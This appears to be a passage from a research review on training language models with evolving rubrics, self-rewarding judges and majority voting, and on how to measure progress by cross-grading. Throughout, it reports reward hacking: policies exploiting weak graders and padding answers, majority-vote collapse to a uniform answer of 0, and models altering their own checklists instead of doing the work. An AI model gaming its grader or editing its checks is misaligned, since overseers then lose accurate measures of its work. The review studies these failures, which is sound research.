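Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used known answers in a related way to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters released in July 2025. According to the technical report for Kimi K2, the model answers open-ended questions and also acts as a critic, comparing the answers in pairs using written rubrics. Some rubrics state general values, others are meant to block known tricks, and human annotators wrote further criteria for particular kinds of task. The report describes updates to the critic but not to the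 rubrics. Moonshot kept training the critic on tasks with checkable results, hoping this would also improve its judgement of open-ended answers.

A critic that gets better at spotting wrong calculations will not necessarily get better at judging essays, though it may be reasonable to hope so. Kimi K2 shows that developers have used self-critique in a large production model, but the report doesn't show how much it helped, because it gives no results for the same model trained without it.

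### Later answers count as better

Li and colleagues train Qwen3-8B without known answers. The model spends 50 steps learning to answer questions and then 50 learning to write rubrics. In the first phase, it writes a rubric for each question without seeing any answers, then writes eight answers. A frozen judge with only 1.7 billion parameters uses the rubric to score them.

In the second phase, the model gets a question with two existing answers, one of which counts as the better. It writes several rubrics, and the judge scores both answers by each. The reward for a rubric is

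*R* = 0.7 × (*s*₊ − *s*₋) + 0.3 × *F*

Here *s*₊ and *s*₋ are the scores of the better and the worse answer, and *F* is 1 if the rubric is in the required format and 0 if not. Suppose the first rubric gives the better answer 0.8 and the worse one 0.5, while the second gives them 0.6 and 0.7. If both rubrics are in the required format, the first gets a reward of 0.51 and the second 0.23, so the model learns to write rubrics more like the first.

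Li and colleagues pair the model's current answer with one it wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier. They treat the later answer as the better one, on the assumption that the model has improved in the meantime, and call this method temporal contrast.

Temporal contrast assumes that the model's answers improve over time. It selects rubrics for telling new answers from old ones, which amounts to telling good from bad only if training is already going well. Suppose the answers have grown from 300 to 400 words for no good reason. A rubric that rewards length will separate the new answers from the old ones perfectly, so the model learns to write such rubrics. In the next phase, those rubrics reward still longer answers, and the cycle repeats. The same could happen if the answers had become vaguer or more flattering. Comparing the rubrics fairly, on the same two answers and with the same judge, doesn't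 prevent this. Shan and Shao list feedback loops among the risks of updating the rubric and the policy together.

The frozen judge partly limits this risk, because a rubric gets no reward for a difference the judge cannot detect. A weak penalty for moving away from the starting model may also help. Neither the judge nor the penalty measures whether a change in the answers is an improvement.

Li and colleagues also tried two kinds of answer pairs that do not depend on time. In one, the model guesses which question an answer was written for and answers the guessed question, and the new answer counts as worse. In the other, an answer the model wrote with the rubric in view counts as better than one it wrote without it. Each kind alone led to an average of 68.6% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 69.3% for temporal contrast. Using all three together gave 67.8%. Most of the method's success therefore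 does not depend on treating later answers as better.

The 69.3% is the main result. Policies trained on rubrics from an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B averaged 67.5%, and those trained on GPT-4.1's rubrics averaged 66.7%. Policies trained with a scalar reward model, which gives each answer a number without stating any criteria, averaged 59.7%. The comparison doesn't include the policy's score before training, so it shows which method did best but not how much each one improved the model.

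About 90% of EvoLM's lead over GPT-4.1's rubrics comes from one programming benchmark, HumanEval+, on which the policy trained with EvoLM scored 86.2% and the policy trained on GPT-4.1's rubrics scored 58.7%. On the other eleven benchmarks, they averaged 67.7% and 67.4%. AlpacaEval is the only benchmark of open-ended writing, the kind of task for which developers most need rubrics. The EvoLM policy scored 42.2% on it, lower than the policies trained on rubrics from GPT-4.1 (45.5%) or from untrained Qwen3-8B (45.9%).

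Li and colleagues suggest that the scalar reward model did badly because its fixed standard could not adapt as the policy learned to exploit it. That may be part of the explanation, but the rubrics from GPT-4.1 did not adapt either, and they led to a result 7 points higher. It must therefore also matter whether the standard consists of written criteria for each question.

#### Training together or in sequence

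Li and colleagues also trained the rubric writer first, with the policy fixed, and then trained the policy with the finished writer. The best average was 68.3%, a point below the main result. However, temporal contrast requires a changing policy, so the rubric writer in these runs had to learn from the other kinds of pairs. When both arrangements used the same kind of pairs, training the two together scored only 0.6 points higher for guessed questions (68.6% against 68.0%) and 0.3 points higher for answers written with the rubric in view (68.6% against 68.3%).

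The interval between switches also made little difference. Switching every 2 steps gave 67.9%, every 10 steps 68.5%, every 20 steps 68.6%, every 50 steps 69.3% and every 100 steps 68.7%. Li and colleagues think that neither role has time to settle when switches are frequent, and that the rubric writer learns from outdated answers when they are rare. This is plausible, but the results tables don't include the spread across repeated runs, and differences this small may be due to chance.

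Other results suggest that chance plays a part. Policies trained with judges of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters averaged 69.3%, 66.5%, 67.1% and 69.0%, a pattern that is hard to explain by judge size. In another variant, the model received no reward for using the right format, and by the end only 23% of its rubrics were well formed. The policy still averaged 69.5%, slightly more than in the main result. The method made almost no difference to another model, OLMo-3-7B, which averaged 64.0% with it and 63.9% with rubrics from an untrained copy.

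#### Rubrics that contain the answer

The rubrics became more specific during training. For a question about the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained model's rubric had five equally weighted criteria, such as whether the answer uses a correct method. The trained model's rubric gave 80% of the weight to whether the answer is 144. Across 100 test questions, the share of criteria that name a specific value or phrase rose from 7% to 19%, and vague labels such as "Keyword Frequency" almost disappeared.

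A judge with 1.7 billion parameters can check for the number 144 more reliably than it can assess a proof. The prompt for writing rubrics recommends a criterion that states the answer, with a weight such as 0.8, so the model did not discover this approach entirely by itself. The approach depends on the rubric writer solving the problem correctly. If it wrote 140 instead of 144, the judge would reward wrong answers, and nothing in the loop would correct the mistake.

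### Frozen models check the criteria

EvoRubric also has no known answers, but Guan and colleagues keep more of the grading fixed. For each question, one training step has five parts:

1. The policy writes eight answers.
2. The same model reads the answers along with the base criteria, which never change, and any criteria stored from earlier steps. It then writes four new sets of up to ten criteria each.
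3. The verifier, a frozen copy of the untrained model, rejects criteria that are false, repetitive or irrelevant.
4. A frozen grader, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, scores all eight answers by the base, stored and new criteria.
5. The set whose scores agree best with those of the other three goes into a store of up to ten criteria for that question. Stored criteria that every answer meets drop out, and so do the oldest when the store is full.

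The model then learns in both roles. As a rubric writer, it gets a higher reward for criteria that pass the verifier, separate the answers and agree with its other sets. Because one model wrote all four sets, they can agree and still be wrong, for example if they all reward the same false claim about insulin. The verifier is meant to catch such errors, but it is a copy of the same model and may share some of them.

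The base criteria and the evolving criteria each contribute a score between −1 and 1, so half of the standard is fixed. This protection weakens when answers do equally well on the base criteria, as the two insulin answers did, because only the evolving criteria can then distinguish them.

Guan and colleagues trained models of two sizes and averaged the results over five benchmarks in medicine, writing and science:

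| Training | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.30 | 54.53 |
| Fixed rubric | 52.90 | 59.05 |
| Evolving rubric from a separate, untrained model | 53.19 | 59.07 |
| EvoRubric | 56.28 | 61.13 |

When an untrained model of the same size revised the rubric, the gain over a fixed rubric was only 0.29 points at 8B and 0.02 at 14B. Changing the criteria therefore helped little by itself, and the quality of the new criteria seems to matter more. When GPT-4.1 wrote the rubric instead, the 8B model scored 42.25 on the medical benchmark HealthBench, compared with 39.53 with the untrained writer and 45.13 with EvoRubric.

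Some of EvoRubric's gain may come from making up for weak initial criteria. The 8B model wrote its own base criteria before training and scored 38.89 on HealthBench with those alone. A fixed rubric written by experts raised the score to 41.83, a gain almost half as large as EvoRubric's. Adding evolving criteria to the experts' rubric raised it to 44.64, so revision still helped when the initial criteria were better, but by 2.8 points instead of 6.2.

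#### Removing one part at a time

Guan and colleagues repeated the medical training of the 8B model with single parts removed. LLMEval-Med is a Chinese medical benchmark.

| Version | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Full EvoRubric | 45.13 | 53.75 |
| No training as a rubric writer | 41.58 | 49.93 |
| No reward for criteria that separate the answers | 38.92 | 51.11 |
| No reward for agreement between sets | 40.80 | 50.16 |
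| No stored criteria | 42.26 | 52.41 |
| No verifier | 43.13 | 47.81 |

Without a reward for criteria that separate the answers, the HealthBench score was almost the same as with a fixed rubric.

Removing the verifier had a more worrying effect. The model still did fairly well on HealthBench, but on LLMEval-Med it scored below the untrained model's 49.25, so a developer who looked only at HealthBench might have missed the problem. Three annotators with experience of medical rubrics examined the stored criteria for 20 questions and found that 39.06% were invalid without the verifier, compared with 5.10% with it. Of the 192 criteria stored without the verifier, 30 conflicted with medical facts and 10 rewarded length for its own sake.

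The verifier slowed the build-up of errors but did not stop it. The share of invalid criteria at the end of each pass through the training data was:

| 8B model | First pass | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the verifier | 1.08% | 2.01% | 4.52% | 5.10% |
| Without it | 12.08% | 24.24% | 33.12% | 39.06% |

The verifier agreed with the annotators on 78.5% of criteria, so some bad ones were bound to get through. Training stopped after the fourth pass, and it is unclear whether the error rate would have levelled off.

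The criteria also became less varied. The share of stored criteria that were valid, distinct from one another and different from the base criteria fell from 89% after the first pass to 75% after the fourth. The total number of stored criteria also fell, so the number that annotators counted as useful dropped from 165 to 118. For the 14B model, the useful share fell similarly, from 92% to 76%. These declines could mean that there were no more real differences between the model's answers to identify, or that the model had stopped identifying them.

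### Answer keys, model graders and human judges

The smallest gains in the first table, those of RLCER and EvoLM, come from benchmarks that mostly have answer keys or automatic tests. Language models graded the final results of DR Tulu, RARE and EvoRubric. The tasks differ too, so this comparison does not prove that model graders exaggerate the gains, but they can do so if the policy has learned what a particular grader scores highly. The risk is greatest with RARE, because GPT-5.4 both revised the rubrics and scored the final test. Guan and colleagues reduced this risk by using Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no part in the training, for the final scores.

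Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced which. The majority favoured RARE's script in 38 pairs and the fixed rubric's in 13, with no clear preference in 9.

The human results for EvoRubric are mixed. Three annotators compared answers from its 8B model with answers from models whose evolving criteria came from an outside writer, for 50 medical questions. The figures are the percentages of questions on which EvoRubric won, tied and lost:

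| Quality | Against an untrained writer of the same size | Against GPT-4.1 as the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 20 / 52 / 28 | 36 / 18 / 46 |
| Factual correctness | 40 / 22 / 38 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Conciseness | 54 / 36 / 10 | 68 / 18 / 14 |
| Relevance | 58 / 30 / 12 | 62 / 26 / 12 |
| Safety | 16 / 76 / 8 | 16 / 68 / 16 |
| Overall | 42 / 30 / 28 | 48 / 14 / 38 |

EvoRubric's answers were more concise and relevant, but no more accurate, and they were somewhat less complete. The lower completeness is surprising because the method looks for missing criteria, many of which reward additional detail, as in the insulin example. Overall, EvoRubric won 21 comparisons and lost 14 against the untrained writer, and won 24 and lost 19 against GPT-4.1. With so few questions, either lead could easily be due to chance.

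## What happens when little outside the loop holds the criteria in place?

EvoRubric and the other methods with evolving rubrics all keep part of the grading out of the trained model's control. Some other training methods rely mostly on the model's own judgement for the standard. In experiments with these methods, training often helped at first, then stopped helping or did harm.

### From fixed principles to self-rewarding models

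*Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced a way to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmful answers. Developers at Anthropic wrote a short list of principles, and a language model used them to criticise and compare answers. The principles stayed the same during training, although one aim of the method was to let developers change the objective without collecting new labels. Shan and Shao note that even with fixed principles, over-optimised models fell back on boilerplate and gave overly harsh replies.

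Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the model in training do the judging. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 sample evaluations that agreed with human rankings. Each self-rewarding round then had four steps:

1. A fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer out of 5, three times over, and the program averages the scores. The five criteria (relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise) never change.
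4. Training makes the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely.

GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.94% of the comparisons before the first self-rewarding round, 15.38% after it and 20.44% after the second. It also got better at judging answers. But it did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, so Yuan and colleagues suggested that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge. They expected the gains to level off eventually.

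*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports four rounds of training with a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which started with a win rate of 22.9%. With self-rewarding alone, the win rate rose to 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5% over the four rounds, so the last round added only 0.6 points. In the new method, the model also compared pairs of its own judgements and learned to produce the better kind. It trained as a judge only in the first two rounds, but its win rate was still rising in the fourth, when it reached 39.4%.

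In both versions, the model favoured long answers as a judge, which would have made its answers longer in every round. The model did not correct this bias itself, so the developers had to. They made the program choose the shortest of the answers with nearly the top score. If scores run from 2.5 to 4.5 and "nearly" means within a tenth of that range, a 300-word answer that scores 4.4 beats a 600-word answer that scores 4.5. Having the model judge its judgements did not remove the bias, because it preferred long judgements too.

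*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addressed the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge single steps of reasoning instead of whole answers.

### Training on a majority vote

Majority voting rewards answers that match the model's most common one, so even less of the standard comes from outside the model. The rule is fixed, but the answers it rewards change as the model changes.

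In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B mathematics model this way, with 32 answers to each problem. On DAPO, a set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy on separate tests at first rose about as fast as it did when training used known answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at roughly twice the original model's accuracy, then fell sharply while the reward jumped. By the end, the model gave nearly the same final answer to every question.

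*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from step 846 of a similar run on science questions. One question was about making a sugar solution of a certain strength, and another was about the top speed of a wheel. The model's reasoning reached the correct results, 68.4 grams of sugar and a speed of *τ*₀/*k*, but it gave 0 as the final answer to both. All its attempts agreed on 0, so they earned the full reward.

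The training selects answers for agreement, and this is selection in the ordinary sense as long as the answers differ. At first it favours correct answers, because the most common answer is often right. Once every attempt gives the same answer, they all get the same reward, and selection has no differences left to act on.

He and colleagues tested five rewards based on agreement or confidence, and accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. One reward was the probability of the whole response, which shrinks with every added word, so the model's responses became too short. Two others rewarded low average uncertainty per word, and the model learned to repeat itself. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

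The number of training problems mattered more. In runs of 600 steps, training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but became unstable with 512 or more. Ding's theory of a preference shared by all problems would explain this. Small sets were safe even when the majority answers were wrong. When He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which almost all its majority answers were incorrect, it kept getting those problems wrong, but its accuracy on other tests improved.

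### Meeting the wording of a rubric

A written rubric can also reward the wrong thing. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that models also exploit the flaws in ordinary rubrics, which are less obvious than the ones Gallego planted.

In one study, researchers trained a 7B model on medical and science questions, with another model grading its answers against fixed rubrics. Three strong models from different developers checked the grades. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected. With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The most common mistake was to credit a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and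 28%, with no upward trend.

The stronger grader did not make the answers better overall. When the three checkers compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model's on 85.8% of questions. When they compared them without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training changed the average ratings as follows:

| Quality | Change |
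|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The decline probably occurred because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell slightly. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether different weights would have prevented the decline, and they ran each kind of training only once. The checkers were language models, although they had agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agree with one another.

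Models that could edit their own checklist have sometimes altered it instead of doing the work.

### Three failures and their remedies

Training without much outside control can fail because the criteria drift, because they become too easy, or because the grader shares the policy's errors. Each problem has a different remedy, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

#### Drift

Under majority voting, the answers that count as correct can drift even though the rule stays the same. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that the majority answers became steadily less accurate before the model's performance collapsed. Training stayed stable when the researchers left out the wrong majority answers. This supports drift as the cause, but leaving out those answers is not a practical remedy because it requires already knowing which answers are wrong, which would make the vote unnecessary.

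A more practical remedy is to take the labels from a model that does not change. Shafayat and colleagues trained on stored majority answers from the original model. The training remained stable and did about as well as training on fresh votes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a compromise called Co-Rewarding, which uses a teacher model that changes slowly. For written criteria, a frozen verifier plays a similar role, and EvoRubric accumulated many more invalid criteria without one.

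Freezing the labels may slow learning. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that a frozen model's labels were nearly as accurate as the current model's but moved the policy much less in the direction that correct labels would. Their training runs were short, whereas Shafayat and colleagues followed training past the point of collapse. Fresh labels may improve the policy faster at first and frozen ones prevent collapse later.

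A small set of known answers can also show when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues found that about 170 of the DAPO problems (1%) were enough to identify a point close to peak accuracy on all their tests.

#### Criteria that become too easy

The remedy for saturated criteria is to make the test harder, as RARE does by replacing them.

Developers can make the questions harder instead. In R-Zero, which He and colleagues discuss, one model writes problems for another to solve. The writer's reward is highest when the solver is about 50% confident, so the problems get harder as the solver improves. But the solver still learns from the majority vote among its own answers, which is more likely to be wrong on hard problems.

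Harder problems may therefore speed up drift. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, the collapse came considerably later, and accuracy kept improving over several passes through the data. They could identify the easy problems without known answers by choosing those on which the model's attempts agreed most often.

#### Shared errors

A grader that makes the same mistakes as the policy will reward them. In majority voting the grader and the policy are the same model, so it is surprising that the method works. Wilson and colleagues explain its success by how errors on different problems combine. A training step uses many problems at once, and less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a problem comes from that problem's own answers. Wrong labels do little harm if they push the model in unrelated directions, because most of their effects cancel out.

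To test this, Wilson and colleagues took correct labels, flipped some of them, and estimated how closely the resulting update matched the update from correct labels, on a scale from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite direction). With 20% of the labels flipped at random, the match was still about 1. When they flipped 20% according to answer length, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right, it fell to 0.29. With 31% flipped by that rule, it was −0.13, so training would have made the model slightly worse.

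In all five models examined, the errors of majority voting were close to random in this sense. Even so, after 20 steps, the accuracy of the model's majority answers on a mathematics test had risen from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority voting, compared with 84.5% with correct labels. The errors of majority voting also built up slightly faster than random errors would. A model that answers 0 to every question is an extreme case of shared error. However, the experiment ended long before the usual point of collapse, so it does not show how initially scattered errors become shared.

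This distinction also helps explain why a preference for long answers is so damaging. It pushes the model the same way on every question, so using more questions does not cancel it out. An occasional mistake about insulin is less likely to affect how the model answers other questions.

The remedy is a check that does not share the policy's errors, such as a program, a set of known answers or a grader from another developer. A grader must also be accurate, which GPT-4o-mini was not, although it was outside the loop. Hwang and Hwang proved that encouraging variety is not enough. Ding tried a bonus for varied answers across a batch. The bonus stopped a small network from giving everyone the same answer, but the network then failed in another way and lost accuracy.

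A model may be able to check itself when checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues trained models on puzzles about combining given numbers to reach a target, and had each model check its own solutions. The checks became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit them, but then recovered, and accuracy on new puzzles kept rising. The method depended on the model's ability to follow instructions, and models without instruction training succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts. The method is also unlikely to carry over fully to essays or medical advice, where checking an answer can be as hard as writing one.

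### The case against fixed rubrics

Keeping the criteria fixed does not solve these problems either. The rubrics in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues never changed, and the stronger grader applied them fairly well, yet the answers became longer and less accurate. People or models that write a rubric before training cannot foresee every fault the training will produce, such as the unwanted code in DR Tulu's answers.

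Some researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit without rewriting them in response to the policy. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each step, so the rubric varies during training. It measures exploitation by the gap between the training grader's scores and those of a stronger grader from another model family. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flaws in the rubric before training begins. Dropping criteria at random cannot penalise a fault that no criterion covers, and repairs made beforehand can address only the faults someone has thought to look for.

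The case for revising rubrics during training is therefore strong, but revision helps only if whoever approves the new criteria can recognise the faults. A model that prefers long answers may never propose a criterion against padding, or may apply one too leniently.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is an example of slower revision. The January 2026 version replaced a list of separate principles with a longer explanation of how Claude should behave and why, and kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Anthropic asked earlier Claude models for comments on it. Claude models also use the document to write training data and rank possible answers, so they help to apply the standard as well as shape it. But Anthropic decides its content, and people can examine a proposed change before any model trains on it. The slower pace also means that a fault in the current version can go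 on affecting training until the next revision.

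## How can progress be measured when answers and rubric both change?

A score depends on both the answer and the rubric, so it can change when either one does. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* describes a test in which one model judged the same correct security reports by two checklists. About 96% of the reports passed the checklist written by a person, and 4% passed the one written by a language model. Switching from the model-written checklist to the human-written one during training would raise the score sharply even if the answers stayed the same. Changing the rubric can also lower scores. In the best-performing version of *RARE*, replacing criteria that all eight scripts had met lowered the unchanged scripts' average on that part of the rubric from 1 to 0.82.

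### Fisher's split

The geneticist and statistician R. A. Fisher dealt with a similar problem in 1930. According to his "fundamental theorem", natural selection raises fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness, so it works faster when the heritable differences are larger. For about forty years, most biologists took this as a claim about how the average fitness of a population changes, and objected that the average can fall. George Price in 1972 and Warren Ewens in 1989 showed that Fisher had meant only part of the change. Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, writes the total as

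Δ*W̄* = (*W̄′*|*E* − *W̄*|*E*) + (*W̄′*|*E′* − *W̄′*|*E*)

*W̄* and *W̄′* are the average fitness of the old and new populations, and the letter after each vertical bar shows whether fitness is measured in the old environment (*E*) or the new one (*E′*). The first term compares both populations in the old environment, and Fisher attributed this difference to natural selection. The second term keeps the new population and changes the environment. Fisher called this change the deterioration of the environment, because competitors improve too. He expected the two terms to nearly cancel, because no population can grow or shrink forever.

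*The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) proves that the two terms cancel exactly for relative fitness, which is a type's number of offspring divided by the average. Suppose two equally common types leave three offspring and one. Their relative fitnesses are 1.5 and 0.5. After one generation the first type makes up 75% of the population, so the average rises from 1 to 1.25 if each type keeps its old value. But relative fitness always averages 1 when recalculated, so the second term is −0.25. Similarly, advantages in GRPO average zero in every response group, so a chart of the average advantage would stay flat however much the model improved.

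Biologists still disagree about how much the theorem shows. Frank compares it to a law of physics that isolates one force without predicting everything that happens. *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* accepts that, on this reading, the theorem is true at least in simple genetic models, "but not really a fundamental assertion".

The split is useful for rubrics either way, since it does not depend on genes. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) treats the theorem as one application of a general formula for a change in an average. But Fisher's second term includes environmental changes that selection caused. If a model's answers prompt a harmful new criterion, the split counts its effect on the score as a change of rubric, even though training led to it. The first term therefore measures how the answers changed, judged by the old rubric, not whether the whole process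 is going well.

### Grading both policies by both rubrics

To apply the split, a developer has to keep the old rubric and the old policy's answers, and grade both policies by both rubrics. This is cross-grading. Here are two possible results, with scores out of 100:

| Case | Policy | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | New | 75 | 58 |
| 2 | Old | 60 | 55 |
| 2 | New | 52 | 70 |

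A training log normally records each policy's score under the rubric in use at the time. In case 1, the recorded score falls from 60 to 58. Fisher's split gives 75 − 60 = +15 for the change of policy and 58 − 75 = −17 for the change of rubric. The new policy scores higher than the old one under both rubrics, and the recorded score fell only because the new rubric is harder. Comparing 58 with the recorded 60 is like comparing a newcomer with an out-of-date stored score in an evolutionary program.

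The size of the gain depends on which change comes first. If the rubric changes first, the old policy's score drops by 20 points, and switching to the new policy then adds 18. But the new policy scores higher than the old one in either order.

In case 2, the logged score rises from 60 to 70, but the new policy scores 8 points lower than the old policy under the old rubric and 15 points higher under the new rubric. Perhaps the old rubric rewarded accuracy and the new one rewards detail, or perhaps the new one corrects a criterion that rewarded padding. We can't tell which from the scores, so anyone who calls the change progress needs a reason to trust the new rubric beyond its being newer. Like Simonton's final utility, the latest standard is biased towards what survived, because training has already shaped the new policy to meet it.

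*RARE* contains a real example of case 1. For 940 revisions from the first half of training, the researchers had the model write eight new scripts at the halfway point and eight more at the end. The judge scored every script by both the replaced criteria and their replacements:

| Scripts from | Replaced criteria | New criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 94.3 | 90.6 |
| End of training | 95.7 | 93.1 |

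The later scripts scored higher under both sets of criteria, yet a log that switched from the old criteria to the new ones would show scores falling from 94.3 to 93.1. The same pattern holds for each of the three types of video. However, the test covers only the criteria that changed, and the judge was the same model that had supplied the training scores. If the policy had learned to exploit that judge, its scores could have risen under both sets without the scripts getting any better.

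Shan and Shao's proposed measure of drift would not detect a rubric that only became harder. If every answer lost 20 points, the old and new scores would still correlate perfectly, but the average would be misleading. They suggest checking the scores against a fixed, capable judge or human ratings.

Regrading can introduce errors. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, rescored saved runs from τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, with newer versions of its grading code. One correct and announced fix moved a model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In another case, the code misread four files, and their scores fell by 59 to 82 points without an error message. A sensible precaution is to regrade the old answers with the old rubric first and check that the score matches the recorded one. Liu recommends keeping the grading code at a fixed version and publishing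 what changes after each regrade.

### Tests against past opponents

Researchers in coevolution faced this problem in the 1990s. A steady win rate of 50% may mean that both sides are improving, that neither is, or that they keep repeating the same strategies. In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed testing the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of earlier generations. Results are comparable if either the player or the opponent stays the same.

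With steady progress, each champion beats all the earlier ones. The three cycling players from the earlier example would give a different pattern. If C is the first champion, B, A and then C again take over:

| Champion | Against generation 1 (C) | Against generation 2 (B) | Against generation 3 (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 (B) | Wins | | |
| Generation 3 (A) | Loses | Wins | |
| Generation 4 (C) | Draws | Loses | Wins |

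Every champion beats its immediate predecessor, but from the third generation on it loses to the champion two generations back, so the results are non-transitive. Over a long run, wins and losses would alternate in bands across the table.

Cross-grading does the same for rubrics if developers keep several checkpoints, or saved copies of the policy from different times. Any single rubric scores every checkpoint and so ranks them in one order. Comparisons can form a circle only when successive ones use different rubrics, as with the novelist's spring and summer standards. Grading the first and third checkpoints by the latest rubric would show whether the third scores lower than the first.

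A program that beats all its ancestors may still lose to an unfamiliar opponent, such as the human-written programs in the Digital Red Queen experiment. For a language model, the equivalent of an unfamiliar opponent is a check that was not used in training.

### Checks during training

Developers have several ways to check progress:

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
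| Fixed base criteria | Loss of qualities that the original rubric covered | Faults that nobody foresaw |
| Graders from another model family | Answers that exploit the training grader's mistakes | Flaws in a rubric they all use, and errors the models share |
| Human comparison | Faults that no criterion mentions | Small differences, and errors the raters do not recognise |
| Tasks with known answers | Wrong answers that the policy and its grader both accept | Changes in qualities that have no answer key |
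| Logs of rubric changes | When the standard changed, and the stated reason | Whether the answers improved |

Fixed criteria are a less independent measure of progress if the model also trains on them. The learning curves of Guan and colleagues have this weakness because they are based on the same base criteria and grader used in training. The twelve quality measures in *RARE* are a better test because the policy never trained on them.

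#### Outside graders

Graders from other model families can show when a rising score no longer reflects better answers. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with a weak grader, its training score rose almost until the end, while its score from three outside graders levelled off. On HealthBench, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Developers also need the outside graders to judge answers without the rubric in order to find faults in it, because removing the rubric reversed these graders' preference in the run with the stronger training grader.

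Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a signal that needs no outside grader. The policy writes answers with the rubric, and a program compares how likely the policy is to write those answers with and without it. The difference shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric rewards. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the outside graders' highest score, so developers could have used it to decide roughly when to stop. Their rubrics were fixed, however. With an evolving rubric, the difference could change because the rubric had changed, unless developers calculated it with a fixed copy.

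#### Human judges

Human comparisons are usually small. *RARE* won 70.8% of its 60 comparisons against a fixed rubric, counting ties as half a win, but the 95% confidence interval is 60% to 81%. These tests, like the human tests of EvoRubric, compared two finished models, so they can show which training method worked better but not whether a model was still improving late in training.

To measure progress, developers could show people answers from early and late checkpoints in random order. The same people should judge both sets in one session, since their ratings may shift over several weeks. This would also test the assumption behind EvoLM's temporal contrast that later answers are better.

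#### Known answers

Answers already known to be good or bad can test rubrics as well as policies, which may help in case 2. If both rubrics grade the same set of these answers, the one that better separates good from bad deserves more trust. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* does this with reports on invented computer systems with planted security flaws. One rubric, which a model had revised after seeing human verdicts, caught every report that left out a risk its author had not foreseen. When a model reviewed this rubric without further human verdicts, it deleted the relevant check as "vague", and the share caught fell to between 8% and 25%.

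Results for good and bad answers need to be reported separately. One model-written rubric rejected 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. If 90% of the test reports are flawed, its overall accuracy is 89%, which looks respectable even though the rubric rejects almost every correct report.

#### Logs of rubric changes

Some training systems limit how the criteria can change. The instructions in *AMARIS* (2026) keep one set of criteria fixed and require every change to the rest to be listed with a reason. *MetaRubric* (2026) allows at most one revision at a time. The model may use an answer to find unclear wording in a criterion, but not to change what the criterion requires.

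A log of wording has limits because a model can give a plausible reason for a bad change. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* tracks rubrics for 100 prompts from step 50 to step 700 of training and finds that the share of criteria naming a concrete expected value rose from 10% to 18%. According to the paper, these figures describe the rubrics' form and do not directly measure how well the rubrics distinguish answers.

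Logs are more useful when developers combine them with known answers. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, models deleted 186 checks while reviewing rubrics. Of these, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only 2 had wrongly failed a correct answer. The most successful safeguard used the record of where each check came from to protect those prompted by human verdicts, and tested proposed edits on labelled examples. On systems not used in those tests, it kept 9 of 10 drifting series of revisions within 5 points of their starting quality.
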